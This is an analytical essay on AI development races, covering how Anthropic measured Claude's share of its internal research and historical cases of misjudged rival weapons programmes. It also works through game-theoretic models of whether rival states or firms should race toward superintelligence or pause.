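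About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for each of its 5,300 employees. They can't be counted as 30,000 extra researchers, because many may be running small jobs for the same engineer or repeating each other's work, and because Anthropic can start more whenever it has the chips. Its research labour has therefore become harder to measure by headcount and easier to measure by compute.

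Nor does 26 percent translate directly into faster research. If AI makes a share *p* of the work go *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If the 26 percent is a share of working time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did that work instantly. But Claude also helps with most of the rest. Suppose, using invented speeds, that the work it leads goes ten times as fast, another 64 percent goes twice as fast and the last 10 percent is unchanged. Research would then go about 2.2 times as fast overall, so 1,000 researchers would do the work of 2,200, and a count of researchers would not show this. The need for human checking can limit the speed-up, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.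 The company nevertheless describes a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Headcount would then understate a laboratory's size by a factor of a hundred or more.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself, largely using Claude. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A systematic error in how Claude judges its own contribution could therefore affect the whole index.

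The steep rise since February is also partly due to how the scale works. A task doesn't count until it reaches AL4, and then it counts fully, so a modest improvement in the model could make many tasks count at once.

Anthropic had reasons to want a high number, since it sells Claude for this kind of work and was about to sell shares. The number also supported Amodei's argument for slowing down. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce the measure with outside validation. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that it also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. Without that check, we should be fairly confident that Claude does much more of the research than it did in February, but much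 less confident that the share is 26 percent.

### How badly have rivals misjudged each other?

Physicists who had fled Europe had good reasons in 1939 to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had just seized. The Allies inferred a large effort from this evidence of ability and interest. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. According to Albert Speer, when he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that June what they needed, they requested so little that he offered them more. Historians usually estimate that the project employed about 70 scientists and cost about 8 million marks, around a thousandth of the $2 billion the United States spent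 on the Manhattan Project.

British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He had set up a team called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned there would be no German bomb. Almost everyone else kept working, even though fear of a German bomb had been the reason for starting the project.

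The missile gap began with a similar inference. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts knew little about Soviet production, so they estimated what the Soviet Union could build if it tried. In early 1960 they forecast that it would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign that year. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the new Corona satellites, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The true figure was about four, while the United States had dozens, because the Soviet Union had never decided to build most of the missiles the analysts had counted.

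Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of these cases to the present argument, because it was about AI and the Japanese government announced it. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, draw on large stores of knowledge and eventually converse in ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might overtake the United States in computing. American companies set up a joint research centre in Texas, and the Pentagon's research agency started a Strategic Computing programme that spent about $1 billion in a decade. Britain planned the £350 million Alvey programme, and the European Community began one called ESPRIT.

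Japan itself spent roughly $400 million on the project. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but these never came close to the promised abilities, and by 1992 ordinary commercial machines had overtaken much of the specialised hardware. Foreign governments were right that the project existed and roughly right about its aims, but they mistakenly treated those aims as a forecast. Taking Eddie Wu's three stages to superintelligence at face value risks the same mistake.

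Outsiders made the opposite error with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which they underestimated. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its work on them, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but they grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

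Four famous mistakes don't show whether overestimates are generally more common than underestimates, but they do suggest that a rival's effort is harder to judge when its equipment has more than one use. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because a launcher is a large object with one purpose, but the equipment that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. AI is somewhere in between. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power is hard to hide from a satellite, but a photograph doesn't show what the chips are calculating. The United States is therefore more likely to misjudge what a big Chinese cluster is for than to miss it, though it could miss a smaller project that had found a much better method.

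Some questions are worth asking of any claim about the size of AI research:

1. What exactly did someone count, and would another measure reverse the conclusion?
2. What did a project or person have to do to qualify as working on strong AI?
3. Does a sum of money cover one year or several, and has anyone actually spent it?
4. How much of the compute goes to research, and how much to serving customers?
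5. How much of the research does AI do, and has anyone outside the company checked?
6. Does the evidence concern what a rival could do, what it says it wants or what it has done?
7. How old are the figures, and who benefits if people believe them?

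## Is racing always in a rival's interest?

The dominance premise holds that each rival does best to keep racing, whatever the others do. If this is true, fear of superintelligence won't stop anyone, even if everyone is afraid. We can test the premise with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, because it requires us to state how much each side would gain or lose under each combination of choices.

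### Two games that look alike

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, the police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both talked.

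*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to show how supporters of racing see a contest between two states. State A's payoff is listed first, and the numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races either way, as does B, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it. An enforced penalty of more than 2 units for racing would help, because holding back would then be each state's better choice whatever the other did.

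Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real contest looks more like a trust dilemma.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A still prefers to race if state B races, but if B holds back, A prefers to hold back too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does. Two states that trusted each other would have no reason to break an agreement not to race, though they could still end up racing if each came to fear that the other would.

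The strong inevitability claim is that even frightened governments couldn't stop racing. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, this holds only if penalties for racing are impossible. In a trust dilemma, it holds only if no inspection or diplomacy could ever overcome the rivals' distrust, which is much harder to show.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much of this debate starts from. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if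 a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at

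*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both push safety down. A high *µ*, which means that skill counts for more than recklessness, pushes it up.

The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply when *µ* = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
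| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that knows its rival is close behind has to skimp on safety to stay ahead, while teams without that knowledge can't tell when the race is close. But when enmity is only 0.5, the risk is lower if every team knows everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. More teams can also lower the risk. With *µ* = 5, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, it falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

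This model assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that no team can stop. At full enmity, a team considers defeat as bad as disaster. The model therefore shows how competition can make AI more dangerous, but not whether rivals would ever choose to hold back.

### When does a pause pay?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, give two states the choice to pause and let disaster be worse than defeat. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has four main quantities besides the gap in capability between the states:

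- *W*, the winner's advantage, is the difference between winning and losing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of lost control, which falls on both states whichever of them causes it.
- *s*, the safety level, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A winner that raced therefore has a 15 percent chance of losing control.
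- *σ* is uncertainty. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck matters.

If both states make the same choice, a state that leads by *Δ* wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal rivals each win half the time. Racing against a state that has paused works like an extra lead of 0.15, which at *σ* = 0.1 raises an equal rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

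If *W* = 1 and the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to a state and racing is worth about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing is therefore worse than pausing once *C* passes about 1.6. The table shows what a state gets at three levels of *C*.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
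| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

Below 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause if the other does. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced, because adding a second reckless competitor would make disaster more likely.

A *C* of 1.6 means the drop from defeat to loss of control is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than living under a rival power has a *C* well above 1.6, while someone who thinks the two are about equally bad has a lower one.

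Whether a trust dilemma ends well depends on how much trust the states need, which varies with *C*. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will, while at *C* = 4, 31 percent is enough. Two governments just above the 1.6 threshold could therefore race even though a stable agreement was available, because neither was confident enough that the other would pause.

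The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If losing is less bad, so that *W* is 0.7, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 but *σ* doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because luck matters more and racing helps less.

The figure of 8.9 assumes that pausing slows a state only a little, so a state that pauses alone still wins 18 percent of the time. If it were certain to lose to a racing rival, as it might be if it stopped work completely, it would do better to race against that rival however high *C* was. The trust dilemma would then begin at a *C* of about 2.3 and have no upper limit.

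In Roussel and colleagues' model, even when both states pause, one of them ends up building superintelligence safely. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether self-interest forces states to be reckless than whether superintelligence will ever exist. Each state also chooses only once, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

### What changes when one side is ahead

Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2 and the other values stay at *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1. The leader wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent.

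Both states race when *C* is below about 1.35, and both pause when it is above about 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader will probably win anyway, so it gains little by racing, but the laggard can triple its chances. The risk of disaster is then about 6 percent, compared with about 15 percent when both race. But a leader that pauses gives its rival a real chance of overtaking it, and politicians may not tolerate that for long.

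These numbers give some support to Dario Amodei's argument that the United States needs a bigger lead before it can slow down, because a lead makes the leader more willing to pause. But it also makes the laggard less willing, raising the laggard's threshold for joining a mutual pause from 1.6 to 3.56. If the model is roughly right, a longer American lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down but harder to get China to do the same.

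### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into one or two. A country a few months behind at that point might never catch up, and he thinks its rival would then have a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote.

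Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously, and he argues for an American lead partly on safety grounds. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend some of that time making its systems safe, but if it were only two months ahead, it couldn't. He dismisses the alternative, an international treaty on safety, as "fanciful". He thinks governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much they could gain by being first, and that one of them could too easily break out of an agreement and win before the others could respond.

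Aschenbrenner's argument makes sense if a small lead is decisive. A rival would be much more tempted to cheat on an agreement, and much harder to stop, if it needed only a few months to gain that lead rather than five years. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone wanting to dominate the world, since two purely defensive governments could reason this way about each other.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed is dangerous. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have or what they plan to do with it, so they assume the worst. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union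 led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten this period, and AGI might then help governments avoid war by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

Kreps argues for speed with openness. Rivals would need to be able to see test results, the scale of training or a data centre's electricity use. She admits that openness may be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. A real race would make this problem worse. Armstrong and colleagues' results also suggest that knowing how close a rival is can encourage corner-cutting, though they were modelling accidents and Kreps is mainly worried about war.

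She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Demis Hassabis is right to expect it in 2028 or 2029, much less of the murky period is left to shorten, and going faster would add little clarity. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed is itself the problem, because AI is hard to make safe and secure and companies already neglect precautions in order to be first.

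### How decisive would a lead be?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that, if so, a race would be disastrous even for the country in front.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for rivals to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. But a nuclear power that expected this would have good reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or missiles aimed at data centres, or it might steal the technology instead. So the United States would risk war if it kept its project secure and lose its lead if it didn't. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this dilemma. China might not understand what was happening, but they think that would remove the reason to race. The United States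 might keep its progress secret, which they think is unrealistic for a project of that size. Or China might expect to win, which they think would leave no time for safety.

They make a similar argument about loss of control. A system strong enough to overwhelm every army would be an extreme threat if its owners couldn't control it, and they would have little time to learn how if it advanced fast enough to outrun every rival. They also warn that whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country, undermining the democracy the race was meant to defend.

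The weakest part of this argument is the prediction of an attack. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union wanted its own. Some Americans proposed a preventive war, but their government never started one. If China struck American data centres, the United States could destroy it in return. Still, a few percent chance of nuclear war would be too large a risk to leave out of the argument for racing.

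Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would be decisive. An AI thirty steps beyond today's might defeat an opponent using today's systems, but that doesn't mean it would defeat an opponent only one step behind. They add that followers can learn from the leader's products, steal its models or sabotage its data centres. An explosion of AI-driven progress could open a much wider gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

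In the RAND collection, political scientist James Fearon also doubts that AGI would upset nuclear deterrence. A state planning to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike couldn't test the plan first, and the enemy could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, even a large lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear power safely invade another.

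Governments could also try to make a lead less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. It would do this partly by making its AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this would lower *W* and make a mutual pause easier to reach, although Frelinger and Mueller don't present it as a way to reach one.

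### How likely is loss of control?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, takes Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a treaty as one of its targets. It uses a simpler model than Roussel and colleagues do. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both sides get 0. A side that builds it has a probability *p* of losing control, which costs everyone *D*. Otherwise it wins and gets *V*. Against a rival that has stopped, building is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, so a self-interested state should stop too once

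*p* > *V* / (*V* + *D*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, a rival should prefer a reliable agreement to a race only when the risk of doom, *p*, exceeds 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so either of them should prefer such an agreement if he thinks doom is more than 9 times as bad as winning is good.

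The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because a state whose rival has stopped can't lose. The fear of defeat therefore never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust a state needs. Suppose *p* is 20 percent, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the two sides have equal chances of winning if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should stop when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to stop. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Aschenbrenner could therefore accept everything in the essay and still expect a race.

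Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races even though it takes the danger seriously. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate America. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision, so the example is mainly an argument about whether agreements can work.

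Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn their prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in three steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race brings more risk of war, misuse and loss of control and leaves safety researchers less time with each generation of AI. Then they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the lead may not be decisive. After these two changes, a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back (3 either way), and better if its rival races (1 rather than 0). Their conclusion therefore depends on the final step, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits they expect from cooperation. Any value above 3 would be enough, but a reader who thinks such cooperation would fail has no reason to accept even a small increase. They also take no position on what a state should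 do if it is certain that its rival will race.

Other models allow for both outcomes. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both games in one model. Roussel and colleagues say this model includes the returns that states earn before AGI arrives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding to the model risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

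Nobody knows the true value of *p*. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent partly on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But typical forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5 percent, and at 5 percent the essay's formula requires doom to be 19 times as bad as winning is good. Many people would say it is, though some would think a long future shaped by their own side was worth an enormous risk.

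### Do leaders believe it?

Governments act on the risks they perceive, so a trust dilemma will do little to prevent a race if leaders think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of losing control of AI is rising. They cite open letters from scientists, polls in which most Americans called AI a threat to humanity, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed.

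This evidence is fairly weak for their purpose. Governments gave up little by signing the declaration, and much of the official activity they describe took place in 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 talked mostly about the danger of losing to China. In the model's terms, Scott Bessent's insistence that it matters who gets superintelligence first suggests he believes *W* is high and either *C* is low or *s* is high, beliefs that make racing look like the best choice.

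Leaders may also have different interests from their countries. A president who faces an election within four years, or a chief executive whose company could fail next year, may care more about falling behind now than about a disaster later. Roussel and colleagues' model treats each state as a single player, a limit they acknowledge.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the 2025 collection that mistaken beliefs can be as dangerous as correct ones. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack first if it feared its rival was about to build an AI that could.

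## Does the answer change when rivals can watch and respond to each other?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, but real developers decide repeatedly over several years whether to slow down. They test each other's new AI systems, read about each other's data centres and can change speed in response. If a firm secretly breaks a promise to go slowly, it gains only the head start it can build before its rival notices. A firm that slows down alone can also speed up again before it has lost everything.

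Repetition can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who will meet again can punish each other for cheating. This works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, each will cheat in the last round, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### From one choice to many

Abraham and colleagues start with two countries choosing once between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

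(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

less the cost *c*. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, which are invented numbers. The gain is 2.4, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2.4 and a trust dilemma if it is above. But if the rival is already accelerating, a country gains 2.4 by doing the same however large *c* is, since it will bear the danger either way.

In the longer version, the countries choose again each round, and each round has only some chance of producing AGI. Suppose that chance is 10 percent, and that each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates in every later round. A country that cheats has the advantage for one round before its rival responds, so its expected gain falls to a tenth of 2.4, or 0.24, and mutual restraint can hold whenever *c* is above that. If cheating took five rounds to detect, *c* would have to be above 0.98.

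That calculation leaves out what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, which Abraham and colleagues include. Restraint is easier if countries earn more in that period by holding back, and harder if they earn less. Suppose each country earns 0.3 more per round when both accelerate than when both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns no more than when both do. Restraint then requires a *c* above 2.94, so repetition makes it harder than it would be in a single choice. Repetition also does harm in Root's model of the United States and China, where the single-choice game ends in mutual sabotage and repeated play makes the rivalry less stable.

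### Choosing a speed at every moment

Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) working paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, models two firms that can change speed at any time rather than in rounds. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety level, meaning the capability that researchers and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once that firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

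A firm with capability *A₁*, whose rival has capability *A₂*, earns profit at the rate

*e*^(*αA₁* − *βA₂*).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. A disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits, and a firm that also cared about other people's losses would be more willing to slow down.

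They compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. Once the firms' capabilities are level with each other and with safety, they advance together at speed *g*. Pacing would delay superhuman AI but not prevent it, because capability keeps growing as fast as safety allows.

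The result depends on the effective hazard, *h*. If the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, *h* is simply that level. If the risk keeps rising, *h* is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same amount. The main theorem has three parts:

- When *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- When *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
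- When *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing what happens when all the firms race with what happens when they all pace. Racing together is faster by 1 − *g*, so each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the hazard is below this difference in profit growth, racing together is worth more than pacing together, even after allowing for disaster, and a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of racing together by going at full speed.

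The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is level with safety and slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the firm slows to speed *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is large enough, this brief period of safety is worth losing the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. For each unit of profit a firm starts with, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or 0.40. Racing forever with a constant hazard *h* is worth 1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *h*), or 1/(2 + *h*).

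| Hazard *h* | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be 16 percent better off if they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival always races, the rival catches up, the race resumes, and the firm that slowed ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed. If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the leading firm would gain by slowing down. So with the same profits and dangers, one pair of firms could race and another could pace, because they expected different things of each other.

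The middle region is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows when a rival's progress does more damage. If *β* rose from 1 to 1.8 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because racing together would hardly raise anyone's profit. Fierce competition here makes the firms' expectations matter over a larger range of dangers, but it doesn't make racing the only possible outcome.

Some developers talk as if they were in that region. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis said "I think so". Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A developer risks little by saying this when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

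Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.6 would move from the middle region into the pacing one. But pacing also requires that safety not be too far behind. Firms that have passed the safety level must pause until safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous during the pause. With the original numbers and a constant hazard of 0.6, two evenly matched firms would do better to keep racing if the pause had to last more than about 0.04 time units. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit would be about 0.12.

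The theorem is a little weaker than "only racing" and "only pacing" suggest. It covers firms that respond to the current position and ignore how they reached it. If firms can also respond to the past, permanent pacing is still impossible below the lower cutoff, but in this example the paper doesn't rule out some mixture of racing and slowing. Its proof that they must race requires *r* + *h* to be above 5, and here it is at most 3.5. Above the upper cutoff, the theorem excludes a plan to race in every situation, because a firm with a small lead would abandon it. But when two firms are exactly level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down while the other keeps going.

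### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms often have more capable models than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, *L*, before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that secretly races throughout this delay builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then finds out and races too, but never closes the gap.

With the example's numbers and a constant hazard, cheating exactly breaks even when

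(1 − *e*^(−*kL*))/*k* + *e*^(−*kL*)/(2 + *h*) = 0.4, where *k* = 1.5 + *h*.

The first term is the value of the profits the cheat earns before its rival reacts, the second is the value of its profits afterwards, and 0.4 is its payoff from pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing can be sustained only if the reaction delay is no longer than about 0.09 time units. At 0.9 the limit rises to about 0.61, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheat as well. At or above the upper cutoff of 1, pacing can be sustained with any delay. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every hazard in this version, so even very high danger doesn't guarantee restraint.

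These time units aren't years. For a rough conversion, suppose that firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that a firm's profit would grow at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year if it raced alone, and that a racing rival would cancel nine tenths of that growth. The cutoffs are then hazards of 0.05 and 0.5 a year, or annual chances of disaster of about 5 and 39 percent. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, pacing lasts only if progress stays hidden for at most about five months. These inputs are all guesses, but they suggest that a wide range of serious dangers could fall in the middle region, where a secret lead of well under a year could be enough to undo restraint.

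The delay may matter more in reality than in the model, where a hidden system brings no profit or danger until its release. A real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, so its secret lead could grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*. The developer could also lose control of the system before any rival knew the system existed. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

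### Is it safer to know where a rival stands?

Cheating is less attractive when rivals can quickly learn that someone has sped up, but knowing how capable a rival is can have a different effect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state trades safety against performance, and a disaster would affect them all. The model compares the same three levels of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

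Here too, states have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Publishing a league table of capabilities could therefore make a one-sided race safer and a close one more dangerous. A system that revealed only whether each firm was keeping to an agreed speed might bring much of the benefit with less of the harm, though evaluators would struggle to report this without also revealing capabilities.

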